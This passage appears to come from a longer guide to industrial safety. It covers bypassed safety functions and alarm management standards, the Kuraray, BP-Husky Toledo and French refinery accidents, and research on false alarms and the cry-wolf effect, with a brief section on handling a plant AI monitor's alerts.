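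With the interlock off, the reactor depended on two operators who were also starting other equipment. The control system issued 552 alarms in three and a half hours, about 160 an hour, and the CSB found that this flood hindered their response. One of them acknowledged the 640 psi alarm within about a minute, but Kuraray's procedures did not specify a response to it. The operators adjusted the flow of gas to the flare 14 times, restricting it to stay within an emissions permit, and nine minutes after the alarm one of them turned the steam up. The control system displayed an instruction to reduce emissions from the flare, but had no equivalent message for high pressure. Neither operator remembered that this reactor's relief system was set to open at 740 psi, compared with 1,150 psi on the plant's other three reactors.

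A separate emergency valve could have sent much more gas to the flare, but to open it, an operator had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's approval and remove a plastic lock from the switch. Kuraray had its restrictions the wrong way round, because one operator could turn off the interlock at a panel without anyone using the bypass procedure, but needed permission to open the valve, which would have made the reactor safer. The CSB recommended removing the restrictions on the emergency valve, and Kuraray has since made it open automatically at high pressure.

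At 10:28 the relief system opened at 719 psi, slightly below its setting, and blew ethylene sideways into an area where contractors were working. A welding machine probably ignited it. The CSB names the direction of the relief system's outlet pipe as the cause of the accident. Kuraray had earlier declined a recommendation to study such releases and did not record why. If the pipe had pointed upwards, probably nobody would have been hurt, even with the switch forgotten. The bypass still matters because the interlock was meant to stop the pressure from rising that far.

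### The next shift in a French refinery

At Kuraray, the crew that switched off the interlock was still on duty when it was needed. ARIA, the French Ministry of Ecology's database of industrial accidents, records a 2005 case at a French refinery in which the people who needed to know about a bypass had not been there when it was put in place.

The refinery heated hydrocarbons by pumping them through tubes in a furnace. The flow carried heat away from the metal, so a safety function was supposed to act if the flow dropped too low. After an earlier incident, the unit ran for three hours at extremely low flow with this safety function bypassed and no compensating measure. Coke, a solid carbon deposit, quickly built up inside the tubes, which overheated and began to deform. Nobody told the day shift what had happened. About 24 hours after the low-flow period, as the crew brought the unit back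 towards normal flow, a tube broke and the furnace caught fire.

The day shift needed to know that the furnace had run at low flow without protection, because switching the protection back on would not have repaired any damage to the tubes. Someone had to decide whether the tubes were fit for use before the crew increased the flow. A handover that lists only the bypasses still open would have left this out. The incoming shift should also hear about any bypasses that have ended since it was last on duty, and the conditions the plant ran under while they were in place.

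After the fire, the environmental authority asked the refinery to formalise its rules on whom to notify of a process incident outside normal hours, and on unplanned shutdowns and the start-ups that follow.

### How difficult a bypass should be

A company can reasonably forbid bypasses of some safety functions while the hazard is present. The CSB cites a worse accident than these, at the Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, in 2004. Bypassing an interlock there made it possible to open the bottom valve of a reactor that was full, hot and under pressure. The vinyl chloride that escaped exploded and killed five workers. No compensating measure is likely to help when a single wrong movement releases the contents of a reactor.

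A general ban on bypasses would make many other safety functions less reliable, because a safety function can fail without anyone noticing until someone tests it. If the reactor's trip fails one time in 200 when it is needed, with yearly tests, it will fail about one time in 40 if technicians test it only at a shutdown every five years. A yearly test with a two-hour bypass keeps the risk reduction at about 191-fold, compared with 40-fold without the yearly test. Marszal says he worries more about testing than about anything else in the design of these systems.

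A bypass is sometimes unavoidable during start-up. A trip that stops a furnace when the flow is low will also prevent it from starting, because the flow begins at zero. Instrumentation Tools suggests building start-up bypasses into the safety controller's logic, where engineers can attach conditions and the bypass is easier to trace. The furnace bypass, for instance, could end automatically once the flow is established or after ten minutes. The alternative is "forcing", in which an engineer sets the controller to use a chosen value regardless of the sensor reading. Both editions of IEC 61511 restrict forcing and require an announcement or an alarm when someone does it.

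Better design can reduce the need to switch off safety functions. If a reactor has three pressure sensors and any two can trip it, a technician can replace one while the other two remain in service. This costs more to build, but it is safer than asking a person to watch a gauge.

Stricter permits do not always make the remaining bypasses safer. If a technician has a twenty-minute job at three in the morning and the permit needs the signature of a manager who arrives at eight, the technician can either wait or connect a wire across two terminals so that the safety controller receives a healthy signal. The wire sets off no banner and appears in no log, so the next shift has no way of knowing about it. The French Ministry of Ecology cites research describing how managers restrict what operators may do after a bypass causes an accident, and operators then find more complicated and riskier ways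 around the automation. The ministry gives no figures for how often this happens.

The same review describes a 2009 accident at a French power station, where an operator overrode the high-level and very-high-level limits on a set of fuel tanks to keep filling them, and 22 cubic metres of oil overflowed. According to the ministry, operators are more inclined to do this when they distrust a system that gives frequent false alarms or reduces production. Repairing a trip that keeps activating for no reason may therefore prevent more bypasses than requiring another signature on the bypass form.

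A sensible approval process is quick for short, familiar jobs and slower as the risk grows. Engineers could assess the bypass for the yearly test of the reactor's trip once, write down the compensating measure, and let the shift supervisor approve the bypass at any hour for up to two hours. An unplanned bypass would need approval from an on-call engineer, and an extension would need approval from someone more senior. The company can check whether people are using the system by comparing the bypass log with its maintenance records. If technicians replaced 30 trip sensors on running units last year and the log lists 12 bypasses, some of the other 18 replacements probably involved informal bypasses.

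## How alarms are defined, acknowledged and silenced

An alarm is much easier to switch off than a trip. Bypassing the reactor's trip takes a permit, a key and two signatures, but an operator can often silence the 8 bar alarm from the screen in a few seconds. Silencing the alarm also removes a layer of protection, because an operator who hears nothing may not start the standby pump.

Two closely related standards contain the usual rules. The International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineering association, published ISA-18.2 in 2009, and IEC adapted it into IEC 62682 in 2014. ISA revised its standard in 2016, and IEC's 2022 edition included some of those changes.

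### The test for an alarm

Under either standard, a signal is an alarm only if it indicates an abnormal condition and requires a timely response from the operator. Siemens's article *Improving alarm management with ISA-18.2* (Process Online, 2014) calls the need for an operator response the "cardinal rule". *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar test at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory, and adds that the operator must have enough time to carry out the response.

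A signal with no defined response does not qualify as an alarm, however serious it sounds. The operator can only read and acknowledge it, which takes attention away from signals they could act on.

The remedy depends on why a signal fails as an alarm. The high pressure at Kuraray plainly needed a response, but the company's procedures gave none for the 640 psi alarm, so the company should have written one. A signal that shows only that a feed pump is running doesn't indicate anything abnormal, so it should come off the alarm list.

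Signals removed from the alarm list can still be useful as other types of notification. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* gives ISA's names for these types, and the table applies them to the reactor.

| Type | Abnormal condition? | Timely response needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Yes | Yes | Pressure reaches 8 bar |
| Alert | Yes | Usually not | Cooling flow is low for the valve position, but the pressure is normal |
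| Prompt | No | Yes | The next batch is ready and needs the operator's approval |
| Notice | Not necessarily | No | The weekly test of the standby pump has finished |

### Writing the alarm down first

Engineers and operators review proposed alarms in a process called rationalisation. They decide whether each alarm is justified, remove those that aren't, and choose a set point and priority for the rest. A written "alarm philosophy", which ISA treats as central to its standard, guides these decisions across the site.

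The team records its answers before the alarm goes into service so that the operator does not have to work out the response from scratch. The entry for the reactor's pressure alarm might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likely causes | Cooling pump stopped, cooling valve stuck or cooling line blocked |
| Consequence if nobody responds | The trip shuts the reactor down; if the trip fails, the relief valve opens |
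| Response | Check the cooling flow, then start the standby pump or cut the feed; if the cause is still unclear after 5 minutes, press the stop button |
| Time available | 10 minutes before the trip, 15 before the relief valve |
| Set point | 8 bar |
| Priority | High |

A lower set point gives the operator more time to respond but can cause false alarms. The busy operator in the earlier time test needed 12 minutes. To give that operator enough time before the trip, the alarm would have to sound about 13 minutes after the cooling fails, when the pressure is roughly 7.7 bar. If the pressure sometimes drifts that high in normal running, the lower set point would produce false alarms.

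The entry keeps the set point at 8 bar and relies on the stop button instead. The button takes 3 minutes to stop the reactor, so an operator who gives up on the diagnosis after 5 minutes still stops the reactor 2 minutes before the trip would.

An alarm's priority depends on how serious the consequence is and how little time the operator has to respond. The team setting priorities has to decide whether to assume that the automatic trip works. If the trip works, ignoring the alarm leads to a shutdown, and if it fails, the relief valve has to open. Either assumption can be reasonable, but the team should use the same one for every alarm so that the priorities are comparable. According to Process Online, ISA-18.2 recommends no more than three or four priority levels, with at most 5% of alarms given high priority.

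The team also chooses settings that stop an alarm from flickering. With a deadband of 0.2 bar, the reactor's alarm sounds at 8 bar but does not clear until the pressure falls below 7.8 bar. A short delay before the alarm sounds would filter out brief spikes but leave operators less time to respond.

The record helps only if the operator can see it. Process Online recommends displaying the cause, consequence, response and time limit on screen. Hill and colleagues want any time limit to count down live in the alarm message, and they want operators to show in simulated events that they reliably need less time than they have. If the reactor's operators took six minutes to diagnose a cooling failure instead of four, the simulation would show the delay before anyone relied on the alarm.

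### What acknowledgement proves

Suppose the cooling fails and an attentive operator deals with it. The times below follow the earlier example, except the last, which is illustrative.

| Minutes after cooling fails | What happens | State of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Pressure reaches 8 bar and the horn sounds | Active, unacknowledged |
| 16 | Operator acknowledges the alarm and the horn stops | Active, acknowledged |
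| 22 | Operator starts the standby pump | Active, acknowledged |
| 24 | Pressure stops rising | Active, acknowledged |
| 40 | Pressure falls below 7.8 bar | Returned to normal |

Starting the pump does not change the alarm's state. From minute 16 until the trip acted, the state would have been the same if the operator had acknowledged the alarm and done nothing else. At Kuraray, the 640 psi alarm was acknowledged promptly, but the pressure kept rising.

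An acknowledgement normally shows that someone using a particular login pressed a button at a particular time. It does not show that they understood the alarm or acted on it. The OPC Foundation's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) specifies OPC UA, a common format in which equipment and software from different makers exchange data. It allows software to acknowledge an alarm automatically when the condition clears, or when someone acknowledges a related alarm, so an acknowledgement may not even show that a person saw the alarm. An investigator therefore needs to know how the plant had set up its software.

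OPC UA also has an optional second step, called confirming, in which the operator reports having taken corrective action. In the OPC Foundation's example of an overheating motor, the operator acknowledges the alarm, reduces the load on the motor and then confirms. On the reactor, the operator would confirm at minute 22, after starting the pump. A confirmation is more informative than an acknowledgement, but it is still the operator's own report. A falling pressure is better evidence that the response worked.

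The software can also be set to raise an alarm again as unacknowledged if the condition has not cleared within a set time, in case someone acknowledged the alarm and then forgot it. Five minutes would be a sensible interval for the reactor, because at that point the operator should either know the cause or press the stop button.

### Three authorised ways to silence an alarm

ISA-18.2 allows three methods of suppressing an alarm, which means keeping it from the operator while the condition that triggers it is present. The methods suit different people and purposes.

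| Method | Who uses it | Example | When it ends | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving | Operator | A faulty level sensor on the feed tank sets off an alarm every minute | After a preset time | An entry in the list of shelved alarms |
| Suppression by design | Engineers, who build the logic in advance | The low cooling-flow alarm stays silent while the reactor is empty and shut down | When the reactor leaves that state | The approved logic, in the alarm's documentation |
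| Removal from service | Maintenance staff | A technician replaces the sensor behind an alarm | After repair and testing | The reason, any interim alarm, special procedures and the tests needed before return |

Shelving is the quickest of these and the easiest to misuse. OPC UA supports two forms. Timed shelving ends after a fixed period, however often the condition clears and returns. One-shot shelving ends when the alarm returns to normal, which might take weeks if a sensor has failed at a high reading. The plant can set a maximum time for both forms, but the standard makes this setting optional, so a company should check that its software includes the limit and applies it.

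A rough calculation shows why the limit matters. If the operator fails to respond to the 8 bar alarm one time in ten, and shelving it makes failure certain, eight hours of shelving a year raises the average failure rate only from 10% to about 10.1%. If someone forgets the alarm and leaves it shelved for 30 days, the rate rises to about 17%, and the reactor's trip has to act about once in 63 years instead of once in 110. The calculation assumes that cooling failures are no more likely while the alarm is shelved, which is doubtful if it was sounding because of a real fault.

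Some alarms need tighter rules, and IEC has separate requirements for shelving "highly managed" alarms and taking them out of service. The reactor's pressure alarm is a good candidate for this class because the company counts the operator's response to it as a layer of protection. The site could require the supervisor's approval to shelve it, limit shelving to 30 minutes, and have someone watch the pressure in the meantime.

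All three methods leave the alarm working in the background, so the software can still record that the pressure passed 8 bar. Disabling an alarm stops the software from processing it. ISA and IEC have dropped disabling from their alarm standards. The OPC Foundation keeps it only for compatibility with older systems and recommends never using it. After a restart, software that cannot tell whether someone had shelved an alarm must treat it as unshelved. This may annoy the operator, but it is safer than leaving an alarm silent by mistake.

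### Silence without a record

Staff can also silence an alarm outside these methods. Process Online gives the example of an alarm limit changed from 10.0 to 99.99. The alarm still exists and is not listed as shelved, but it may never sound again. ISA-18.2's target for unauthorised suppression is zero. Companies can find altered limits by regularly comparing the running system's settings with the approved ones, but this will not detect an unplugged loudspeaker.

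Even permitted silencing can cause problems if nobody can see which alarms are silent. Hill and colleagues drew on interviews with 15 control-room operators for their guide for the replacement of Fermilab's accelerator controls. Operators there sometimes "bypass" alarms to suit a particular experiment, which here means silencing an alarm, not disabling a safety function. Several said they had to remember which alarms should be active. The right settings changed often and the operators had no proper resource for checking them, so those with many bypassed alarms typically kept personal lists.

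One operator bypassed an alarm, forgot having done so, and remembered only after noticing that the system was behaving oddly. According to the guide, such errors can cause anything from a minor delay to a loss of the particle beam.

Fermilab also had an electronic logbook that covered almost everything operators did. A log lists actions in the order they happened, so to find out which alarms are silent now, an operator has to search back through it for every bypass that nobody has reversed. ISA-18.2 deals with this by requiring current lists of shelved and out-of-service alarms. An operator's personal list of silenced alarms may be accurate, but the next shift cannot see it.

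The guide recommends replacing the bypasses with customisable alarms, so that the system tracks each experiment's special conditions. This would be close to suppression by design. Operators would have less to remember, but someone would have to keep the settings correct, and some experiments change their requirements every week. The interviews do not show how often operators forget a bypass. An accelerator differs from a chemical plant, but a chemical plant that relies on memory or private lists would have the same weakness.

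### What the software records

In OPC UA, an audit record shows who acted, when and what they did. Operators can give their reason in a comment, but they never have to, and they can acknowledge or confirm an alarm without one. A separate command for adding comments rejects empty ones, but operators don't have to use it.

Shelving has also had a comment field since April, when IEC's *OPC unified architecture* (2026), the fourth edition of the international version, added one. Operators can leave the field blank, and the OPC Foundation's text lets software makers offer only the older shelving commands, which lack it. A company that wants a written reason for every shelved alarm therefore has to choose software that includes the field and set up the operator's screen to require an entry.

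An alarm holds only the latest comment on its current state, so a later user can replace or blank the recorded reason. Each change sends a new message, so the earlier text survives if another program stores those messages. PLCnext's *Alarms via OPC UA Server* describes a controller that links each comment to the session's user name, which identifies the author only if operators do not share a login.

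No standard action indicates that an operator checked an alarm and decided it needed no response. An operator who dismisses the 8 bar alarm because the sensor seems faulty will probably just acknowledge it. Unless the operator adds a comment, the record will look the same as if they had acknowledged the alarm and then forgotten about it.

### Where a model's predictions fit

Most predictions from a model, like those from the reactor's AI monitor, are alerts rather than alarms. ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012), a technical report on alarms that use extra logic, gives two reasons. A prediction may not be urgent, or the system that produces it may be unable to treat it as an alarm. For example, the scale that slowly blocks the cooling line is not urgent because a technician may have weeks to inspect it.

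A model's estimate can still trigger a genuine alarm. ISA treats "virtual sensors", models that estimate a value from other measurements, as part of basic alarm design. If a model estimated the temperature at the hottest point in a reactor, engineers could set a limit for it and write a response, as they would for an ordinary thermometer.

Anomaly detection is harder to use as an alarm, because a warning that the readings look unusual may have many causes and engineers cannot write one response for all of them. They could write one for a more specific warning. For example, if the monitor detects a sudden loss of cooling, the operator should start the standby pump. That warning could become an alarm once the company has checked how often the monitor is wrong. The warnings of steam dips at Port Arthur might also qualify if operators had a defined response to them.

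There is little published guidance on such cases. IEC's 2022 alarm standard includes model-based alarming among its advanced techniques, but ISA left predictive alarming out of the 2012 report and suggested that a later version might cover it. According to *ISA-18.2 technical reports for special applications*, by Alford, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, the report does discuss alerts in general. exida notes that ISA-18.2 itself defined alerts but set no requirements for handling them.

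ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) filled part of this gap with definitions and recommendations for alerts, prompts and notices, including those sent to people other than the operator. The guidelines are broad enough to cover a model's predictions but do not mention them specifically, and they are not mandatory.

The software standard OPC UA does not distinguish alarms from alerts. It gives every event a severity from 1 to 1,000 and recommends values above 400 for alarms, so a plant could assign 300 to its AI alerts. In *Expand alarm model to include Alerts and notifications*, Hunkar asked the OPC Foundation to review whether its alarm model covers ISA's other types. The foundation's issue tracker listed the request as acknowledged but still open.

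A company's alarm rules may not cover its AI. If an operator mutes the reactor's monitor for a night because it keeps reporting a harmless pattern, the rules on shelving may not apply, because the monitor sends alerts, not alarms. The company can extend these rules to alerts, so that muting has a time limit and appears on a list the next shift can see. It also has to decide who receives each alert and what happens if that person does not respond.

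## Why operators ignore alarms

When an operator does not respond to an alarm, people tend to say the operator ignored it. "Ignored" can describe at least five different situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

| What happened | Example on the reactor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not see the alarm | It appeared among 60 others and scrolled off the screen | Fewer alarms, and a fixed place on the screen for the most serious |
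| The operator saw it but did not understand it | The message gave a tag number and "HI" | A written cause and response on screen, and practice on a simulator |
| The operator judged it false | The same sensor had failed twice that month | Repair the sensor, and provide a second gauge to check against |
| The operator judged it true but less urgent | A feed pump was leaking at the same time | Better priorities, a second person, or an automatic response |
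| The crew knew about it and tolerated it | The alarm had been on all day and the reactor was still running | Fix the cause, or stop at a limit agreed in advance |

The wrong remedy can make things worse. A louder horn may help an operator who did not see the alarm, but it will only further annoy one who distrusts the sensor. Retraining helps an operator who did not understand the message, but not one who had 60 other messages to read.

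The alarm record rarely shows which of the five occurred. If nobody acknowledged an alarm, the operator probably did not see it, but any of the five could explain an acknowledged alarm. A supervisor who wants to know should ask the operator soon afterwards, in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly.

### Why most warnings of a rare fault are false

An operator who assumes a warning is false is often right, even when the monitor is good. Suppose the reactor's AI monitor looks for minor cooling faults, which are present in 1 of every 1,000 hours. It catches 95% of them and wrongly gives a warning in 1% of healthy hours. Over 100,000 hours, the results would be:

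| | Hours | Hours with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present | 100 | 95 |
| No fault | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings are real, or about 9%. The monitor is right in 99% of all hours, but healthy hours are so much more common that a small error rate produces most of the warnings. In general, if p is the share of hours with a fault, d the share of faults the monitor catches and f the share of healthy hours with a false warning:

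share of warnings that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The monitor catches every fault | 9% |
| False warnings fall tenfold, to 0.1% of healthy hours | 49% |
| Faults are ten times as common, as they might be during a start-up | 49% |
| A second gauge, right 95% of the time and independent of the monitor, agrees with the warning | 64% |

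Better detection would hardly change the share of warnings that are real, because the monitor already catches nearly everything. Reducing false warnings would raise that share a great deal. In a year of continuous running, the operator would get about 9 false warnings instead of 88, along with the same 8 real ones.

Engineers can reduce false warnings by raising the monitor's warning threshold, but the monitor then misses more faults. Ugarov (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, notes that designers have little guidance on where to set a threshold, beyond an assumption that users weigh false warnings and missed faults equally. That assumption suits a reactor poorly, because a missed fault usually does far more harm than an unnecessary check. If the higher threshold made the monitor miss 20% of faults instead of 5%, 44% of its warnings would be real.

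When only 9% of a monitor's warnings are real, operators stop believing it, but checking a warning is still worthwhile if a missed fault would cost more than about 12 times as much as the check. A five-minute look at a flow gauge easily meets that condition. In 2010, controllers at the pipeline company Enbridge explained away leak alarms that turned out to be real.

### What false alarms do to people's responses

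Psychologists call the loss of response after repeated false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, Bliss (1993) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so answered nearly all of the alarms or almost none.

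Matching is a poor strategy if operators cannot tell true alarms from false ones. An operator who answers a random quarter of the alarms will miss three-quarters of the real ones and waste most of their responses.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested how people respond to alarms when they can check whether they are true. Their 256 participants, mostly students, ran a simulated chemical plant control room, where they ordered supplies while an alarm system flagged containers of faulty product. In every group, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. Only the frequency of faults differed between groups, so that between 10% and 90% of the alarms were true. The table gives the results for the groups in which 10% were true.

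| Experiment | Participants, all groups | Conditions | Response to alarms that were 10% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No way to check an alarm | Responded to about 16% by the second half |
| 2 | 80 | A check took about 8 seconds | Checked almost all of them |
| 3 | 60 | A check took about 14 seconds | Still checked most of them |
| 4 | 60 | An 8-second check, but one more task to do | Ignored most of them |

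In the second experiment, participants made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on only 82% when 70% were true, because they checked the unreliable alarms and trusted more of the reliable ones without checking. The fourth experiment is the most relevant to a control room, since it suggests that a gauge for checking alarms is of limited use to an operator who has no time to look at it.

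These tasks were simple. Alarms came one at a time, participants responded with one click, and missing a fault had no worse consequences for them than a false alarm did. Real operators know that a missed alarm can kill someone, which should make them more careful, but they also work with the same alarms for years, which might make them less careful.

Studies of trained people are more encouraging. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar records for 497 alerts that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to the true ones and no more likely to miss them. Like participants who could check alarms for themselves, controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they often acted before the alert.

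Nurses also seem to recognize which alarms require action. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, they took an average of seven minutes to respond to bedside alarms, but under one minute for those that required action. Their responses became slightly slower with each hour of the shift.

Some warnings used in professional settings are much less reliable than the ones Wickens and colleagues studied. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route air traffic control centres were nuisance alerts. Even there, a controller's lack of response is weak evidence of neglect. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts drew no response and that many were very brief, so some may have ended before anyone needed to act.

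Training therefore does not eliminate the cry-wolf effect, and probably matters less than whether the operator has other information and the time to use it. Student pilots have less of both. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, they followed fewer traffic alerts when more of the alerts were false, and their flying improved. Ignoring an unreliable alarm leaves more attention for other work, which helps explain why the habit is hard to break.

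### The alarm flood at Toledo

During an alarm flood, the operator may not have time to decide whether an alarm is true. On 20 September 2022, one control-room console at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, registered 3,712 alarms in about 12 hours, or about 52 every ten minutes. That is about twice the rate at Kuraray. A fire that day killed two brothers who worked at the refinery, Ben and Max Morrissey.

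CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) traces the trouble to a leak on the morning of the fire. The leak forced the crew to shut down a unit that normally took naphtha, a light and highly flammable liquid, from the refinery's crude oil tower. The tower kept running with few places to send its naphtha. Pressure in the tower opened relief valves at least 11 times during the day and stayed above the high-pressure alarm limit for roughly eight hours.

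| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5:30 p.m. | The tower overheats after the night shift abruptly cuts off its light crude oil, and naphtha surges from the top |
| 5:41 p.m. | The drum that collects the naphtha is filling fast, so an operator opens a valve to a gas plant that the crew had bypassed |
| 6:06 p.m. | An operator shelves two high-level alarms on a tower in the gas plant |
| 6:09 p.m. | That tower overflows through the bypass pipe into a drum meant for fuel gas |
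| 6:10 p.m. | The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm sounds |
| 6:17 p.m. | An operator radios the outside crew about the drum |
| 6:20 p.m. | Naphtha reaches the first furnace |
| 6:27 p.m. | The refinery coordinator orders a full shutdown |
| 6:46 p.m. | Naphtha that the brothers had released from the drum to the ground ignites |
| 7:04 p.m. | The valve opened at 5:41 is finally closed |

The operators missed several things, for different reasons. They were filling the gas plant's tower on purpose, so they shelved its alarms as a nuisance. But they did not know that the day shift had closed the tower's bottom outlet, which made it fill faster than they would have expected. The drum's alarm had high priority and its own colour, yet seven minutes passed and another 55 alarms sounded before anyone radioed the outside crew.

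The most useful alarm was also the most frequent. It indicated a high flow from the gas plant, the source of the liquid, to the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. About 18,700 barrels a day were flowing towards the drum and the closed drain could remove only about 9,800, so someone had to shut the valve. The crew outside did not know about the valve and may have thought the liquid was a water-based solution that often collected in the drum.

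Nobody shut the crude unit down in time, although the refinery's rules gave operators the authority to do so. Managers and engineers met that afternoon and decided a shutdown was unnecessary. They noted some steps to steady the tower, but these apparently never reached the night shift. One operator later described the evening's events as a "normal upset" and recalled thinking "we can get this". The refinery's policy on abnormal situations covered a short list of cases, such as the loss of an instrument in a safety system, and set no limits at which a struggling crew should stop. After the fire, the new owner wrote a procedure with such limits. According to the CSB, following it would have stopped the tower or put it into a safe holding mode before noon.

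The alarm flood was one of several contributing causes, and perhaps not the most important. The CSB says only that operators might have found the source of the liquid if they had been less overloaded. An automatic valve closure on high level would have worked regardless of how many alarms were sounding. The project team for the gas plant had considered one in 2016 and called it "good design", but the refinery never installed it.

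### How many alarms are too many

Modern guidance on alarm rates goes back to the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. Five years later, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. The table lists Toledo's figures alongside the limits that the CSB collected from EEMUA, ISA and the ASM Consortium, a group of companies and universities that studies abnormal situations.

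| Alarms in ten minutes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| More than 10 | An alarm flood, according to ISA and others |
| 20 to 100 | "Hard to cope with" after an upset, according to EEMUA |
| More than 50 | High enough for the ASM Consortium to want the effects assessed |
| **52** | **Toledo, average over 12 hours** |
| More than 100 | Operators will very likely stop using the alarm system, according to EEMUA |
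| **281** | **Toledo, highest rate on the night shift** |

Experiments give some support to the limit of ten alarms in ten minutes. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards*, Uhack (2010) found that performance in a pipeline simulator fell severely when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in ten minutes. Grouping alarms by category on the screen made responses faster. The 2015 journal version recommends no more than one alarm a minute. According to *How many alarms can an operator handle?*, the first study's participants were students, and a later study used professional operators and rates of up to 30 alarms in ten minutes. The professionals received fewer of the highest-priority alarms, so the two studies are hard to compare. The mix of alarms probably matters as well as the number, and ten is better understood as a warning level than as a point where people suddenly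 fail.

Removing repeated alarms would have helped at Toledo, but not enough. In the last 75 minutes before the fire, the console produced 765 alarms from 203 sources, and six of those sources accounted for nearly half. The CSB thinks that deadbands and short delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable. But even if each source had sounded only once, the operators would have had about 27 alarms every ten minutes. To get below ten, the refinery would also have needed a system designed to suppress more of the alarms that predictably follow an upset, or a crew that stopped the unit.

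The usual performance measure also hides alarm floods. ISA recommends that a system be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so an operator could be overwhelmed for most of a shift without the site missing its target. The Toledo console met ISA's targets in most months of 2022, and it was in flood for only 0.69% of the time on the day before the fire.

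The CSB therefore recommended that ISA add targets for the number of alarm floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate. ISA replied that it intended to do this and supplied a plan and timetable. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records the response as acceptable and the recommendation as still open in May 2025.

In one of the four recommendations the refinery received, the CSB asked it to adopt EEMUA's alarm guidance for upsets and stop relying on a monthly average. The refinery now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and its process control team reviews each case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The refinery also reviewed its alarms, which greatly improved the crude unit's console. The CSB accepted these changes and closed the recommendation in December 2024, according to its *Recommendation Status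 Change Summary* for the refinery.

The other three recommendations called for engineered protection against overfilling, a broader policy on abnormal situations that tells crews when to stop, and clearer stop-work authority with regular training. Before the CSB published its report, the new owner had already limited flow through the valve to about 10,000 barrels a day, close to what the drum's drain can remove, and made the draining automatic.

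### How a tolerated warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. On the reactor, this might begin when the pressure alarm sounds at 8.1 bar during a hot week. The crew investigates, finds nothing urgent and carries on. The next time the alarm sounds, they remember that 8.1 bar was harmless. By the end of the summer they are used to 8.4 bar, and a new operator learns that this alarm "always does that".

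Each step seems reasonable because experience supports it, but that experience is weaker evidence than it feels. If running with the alarm on has a 1 in 50 chance of causing an accident each shift, a crew has a 67% chance of getting through 20 shifts without one, which would convince most people that a dangerous practice is safe.

The Toledo refinery had such a warning in 2019. During an upset, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the same overfull drum, and naphtha overflowed by the same route into the fuel gas drum. One level gauge on the drum read 100% and another about 65%, because the second was calibrated for a heavier liquid. The disagreement was a sign that the drum contained naphtha. That time, operators cut back the flow before any naphtha reached the furnaces.

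The refinery investigated using the Five Whys, a method of asking "why?" repeatedly until reaching a cause. The investigators identified a piece of equipment that had plugged in cold weather, and both of the resulting actions concerned that equipment. Nobody acted on the overflow or the disagreeing gauges, and both happened again three years later. The investigators had followed one chain of causes to a real fault, which probably made the matter feel closed. After the fire, the refinery added an alarm that sounds when the two gauges differ by more than 10%.

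A company can make alarms harder to tolerate by listing every one that has been on for more than a day, with the name of the person who must fix it and a date. For serious alarms, it should also agree on the conditions for stopping the plant while the plant is still running well. At Toledo, the people at the afternoon meeting had to judge a tower that had already survived several hours of high pressure, which by then looked like evidence that it was safe.

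### How much of the fault is the operator's

People differ in how they respond to unreliable alarms. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 35 people worked with alarms that were false at least half the time. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of them, sixteen answered some, and three answered nearly all. Individual decisions also mattered at Toledo. A different operator might have left the valve shut, and the crew in 2019 cut the flow in time.

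There is stronger evidence that circumstances matter more than the individual operator. When Manzey and colleagues let new participants check the alarms, nobody in the groups with the least reliable alarms ignored nearly all of them, but when the researchers added another task, some participants again ignored nearly all the alarms. Similar people behaved differently because the work was different. At Toledo, the high-pressure alarm continued through two shifts and a management meeting, so blaming the last person at the console would overlook most of the people who had accepted it. Two crews, three years apart, also chose to open the same valve.

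Blaming the operator is also hard to reconcile with how companies calculate risk. The CSB quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who points out that risk assessments assume operators will respond correctly, while accident reports often blame them when they don't. The refinery's own hazard study counted the operators' response to high-level alarms as a safeguard against this overflow. A company that relies on such a response has to make sure operators can carry it out even in difficult conditions.

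Some failures are the individual operator's fault. An operator who has time to respond, understands the alarm and has a workable procedure, but mutes the alarm to have a quiet night, has behaved badly. A fair test is whether another qualified operator with the same screen, workload and information would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining the first operator will not prevent others from repeating the failure, and it may make operators less willing to talk about alarms they no longer trust.

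## How an AI-generated alert should escalate

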